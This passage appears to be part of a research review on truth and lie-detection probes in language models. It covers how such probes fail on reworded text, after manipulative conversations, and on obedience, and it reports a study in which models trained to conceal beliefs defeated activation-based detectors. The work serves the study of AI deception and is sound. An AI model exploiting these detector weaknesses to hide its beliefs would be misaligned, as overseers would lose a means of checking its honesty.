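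Truth probes also work less well on unfamiliar wording, even though they don't simply measure probability. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, added typos to statements, translated them or rearranged their words to sound like Yoda from Star Wars. The less the statements resembled the model's training text, the harder it was to separate true from false, even for probes trained on the altered versions. This also happened with the misconceptions in TruthfulQA.

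A conversation can even reverse a probe's ratings of true and false answers. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Gemma 3 a script in which a model talks about the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. Afterwards, the probe rated false answers about the conversation's subject as more factual than true ones, while its ratings on basic science hardly changed. The researchers had trained the probe to withstand a simpler trick, in which a user announces that it is "opposite day". In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that even context irrelevant to a statement's truth often changed a probe's output.

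### Probability, obedience and belief

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, separated truth from several of its rivals in one study. They had three models answer as 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician. They then placed both the character's answer and the correct one after the same description of the character, so that a probe couldn't rely on the description.

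In the first of three further tests, the true answer was less probable than the false one. In the second, it contradicted a character's private belief. In the third, it broke an instruction. A model was told to give the sum of 7 and 6 in square brackets, but the right answer appeared as "(13)" and a wrong one as "[11]". The table shows how five of the probes scored on Llama 3.3 70B.

| What the probe learned from | Answers in character | Truth is improbable | Character believes otherwise | Truth breaks an instruction |
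|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statements | 0.61 | 0.98 | 0.62 | 0.07 |
| The same statements as chat replies | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.79 | 0.11 |
| Answers to "Did you lie?" | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| About 130,000 honest and dishonest replies | 0.90 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.03 |
| Statements plus orders to answer falsely | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The first two probes, which follow work by Marks and Tegmark and by Bürger and colleagues, easily passed the probability test. But they nearly always ranked a false answer that followed instructions above a true answer that violated them. Models usually answer correctly when they follow instructions, so a probe meant to detect truth can easily detect obedience instead. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar problem in which a probe trained only on cases where a model answers truthfully can't distinguish the correct answer from the answer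 the model gives.

Von Klinski and colleagues developed the last probe and trained it on data that included cases where obeying meant answering falsely. Its success shows that better training data can rule out known signals that a probe might learn instead of truth. There are probably other such signals, because on another model the "Did you lie?" probe passed all three special tests but scored only 0.17 on answers given in character.

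Even the best probe in the table may track belief instead of truth. Because they wanted to detect lies, Von Klinski and colleagues discarded every question the model got wrong when it answered as itself, so the truth always matched the model's usual belief. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (2025) tested probes on models' own answers, which include sincere errors, and suggests that the probes detect what a model believes. The probes' output helped predict whether a model would take back an answer.

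Detecting what a model believes is hard too. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained models to hold beliefs that they would conceal, and used the models' written reasoning to check that they held them. Every detector based on activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie.

Some evidence suggests that models distinguish truth from popular belief. Sturgeon and colleagues trained a second probe to separate falsehoods that people of a past era believed from falsehoods they didn't. Its direction was almost at right angles to the truth probe's, so the model doesn't seem to represent "people believed this" and "this is true" as the same thing. But later writers had corrected those false beliefs, so the model could have learned the difference from their corrections.

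### When every writer shares the error

Levinstein and Herrmann worry that a probe may pick up what is commonly believed instead of what is true. The argument is stronger for errors that nobody has corrected, because a model may have no way to learn to tell them from truths, and no probe can find a distinction that the model could not learn.

1. Pretraining shapes a model only through the text in its corpus.
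2. On some question, every writer holds the same false belief, and nothing that anyone writes depends on the true answer.
3. We can therefore imagine another world in which the belief is true and people write exactly the same text.
4. The same training process, applied to the same text, produces the same model in both worlds.

Nothing in the corpus distinguishes the two worlds, so the model's "truth" feature must classify the belief the same way in both, and it will be wrong in one of them. A feature for "careful people believe this" would fit the text equally well in both worlds.

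The argument is valid, but it doesn't apply to the knuckle myth, because some writers deny the myth, or to the old chromosome count, because modern textbooks give the right number. The same argument applies equally to a person who learns only from a library.

Training may teach a model the shared belief even where the text contains clues to the truth. In a corpus that ended in 1950, a sentence about the number of human chromosomes would nearly always continue with "48". Representing the true number, 46, would help the model only if it improved predictions elsewhere, such as in reports of individual counts.

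### Errors that clash with other facts

The best reply is to dispute the second premise. People write down measurements, calculations and observations without noticing everything that follows from them, so the true answer may affect what they write even when it doesn't affect their opinions.

Mathematics gives the clearest cases. In 1769 Leonhard Euler conjectured that no fifth power is the sum of fewer than five positive fifth powers. The conjecture stood for almost two centuries, until Leon Lander and Thomas Parkin found in 1966 that

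27⁵ + 84⁵ + 110⁵ + 133⁵ = 144⁵.

Both sides equal 61,917,364,224. The rules of arithmetic already implied this, so discovering it took no new observation. A model trained only on books that endorsed the conjecture could still refute it by finding these numbers and doing the sum.

Questions about the world are harder to answer from text. Theophilus Painter, the zoologist whose count of 48 chromosomes became standard, had reported in 1921 that his clearest preparations showed only 46. This remark would have given a model some evidence against the textbooks, but not enough to overrule them. Tjio and Levan settled the count with better preparations, which reading could not have supplied.

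To correct a shared error from text, then, a model has to connect facts that may be in separate documents, notice that they conflict and work out which is wrong. Ordinary training doesn't seem to do this reliably. The models in Krestnikov's experiments generally didn't prefer the truth to a coherent false rule, even in arithmetic. Probes also do poorly on statements that take several steps to check, so a model seems more likely to find such errors by reasoning at length than by using an immediate truth feature. But reasoning can fail too. It didn't correct the beliefs that Slocum and colleagues implanted.

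Models can already find many errors in scientific papers. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system found 71 of them, and all the systems together found 93. The seven they missed were all deletions of information. However, Litvak didn't count false alarms, and those may be common. In *Do Large Language Models know Which Published Articles have been Retracted?* (2026), three models reported "clear errors" in most of the published articles they read. One model reported them in over 90% of the articles in six journals. A manual check of some of these reports found that they ranged from wrong to trivial to plausible.

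If a model flags 90% of sound articles, its warning multiplies the odds that an article is seriously flawed rather than sound by at most 1/0.9, or about 1.1, even if it flags every seriously flawed one. A planted error is also easier to recognise than one a whole field accepts, because the rest of the paper, or other papers, may contradict it.

Neither study tested whether a model can correct an accepted error. Researchers could test this by training a model only on text from before 1956, letting it reason at length, and asking it which accepted scientific claims are probably false. They would count the errors it found, such as the claim that humans have 48 chromosomes, and the true claims it rejected. Probing the same model would also show whether its "truth" feature favoured 46 or 48.
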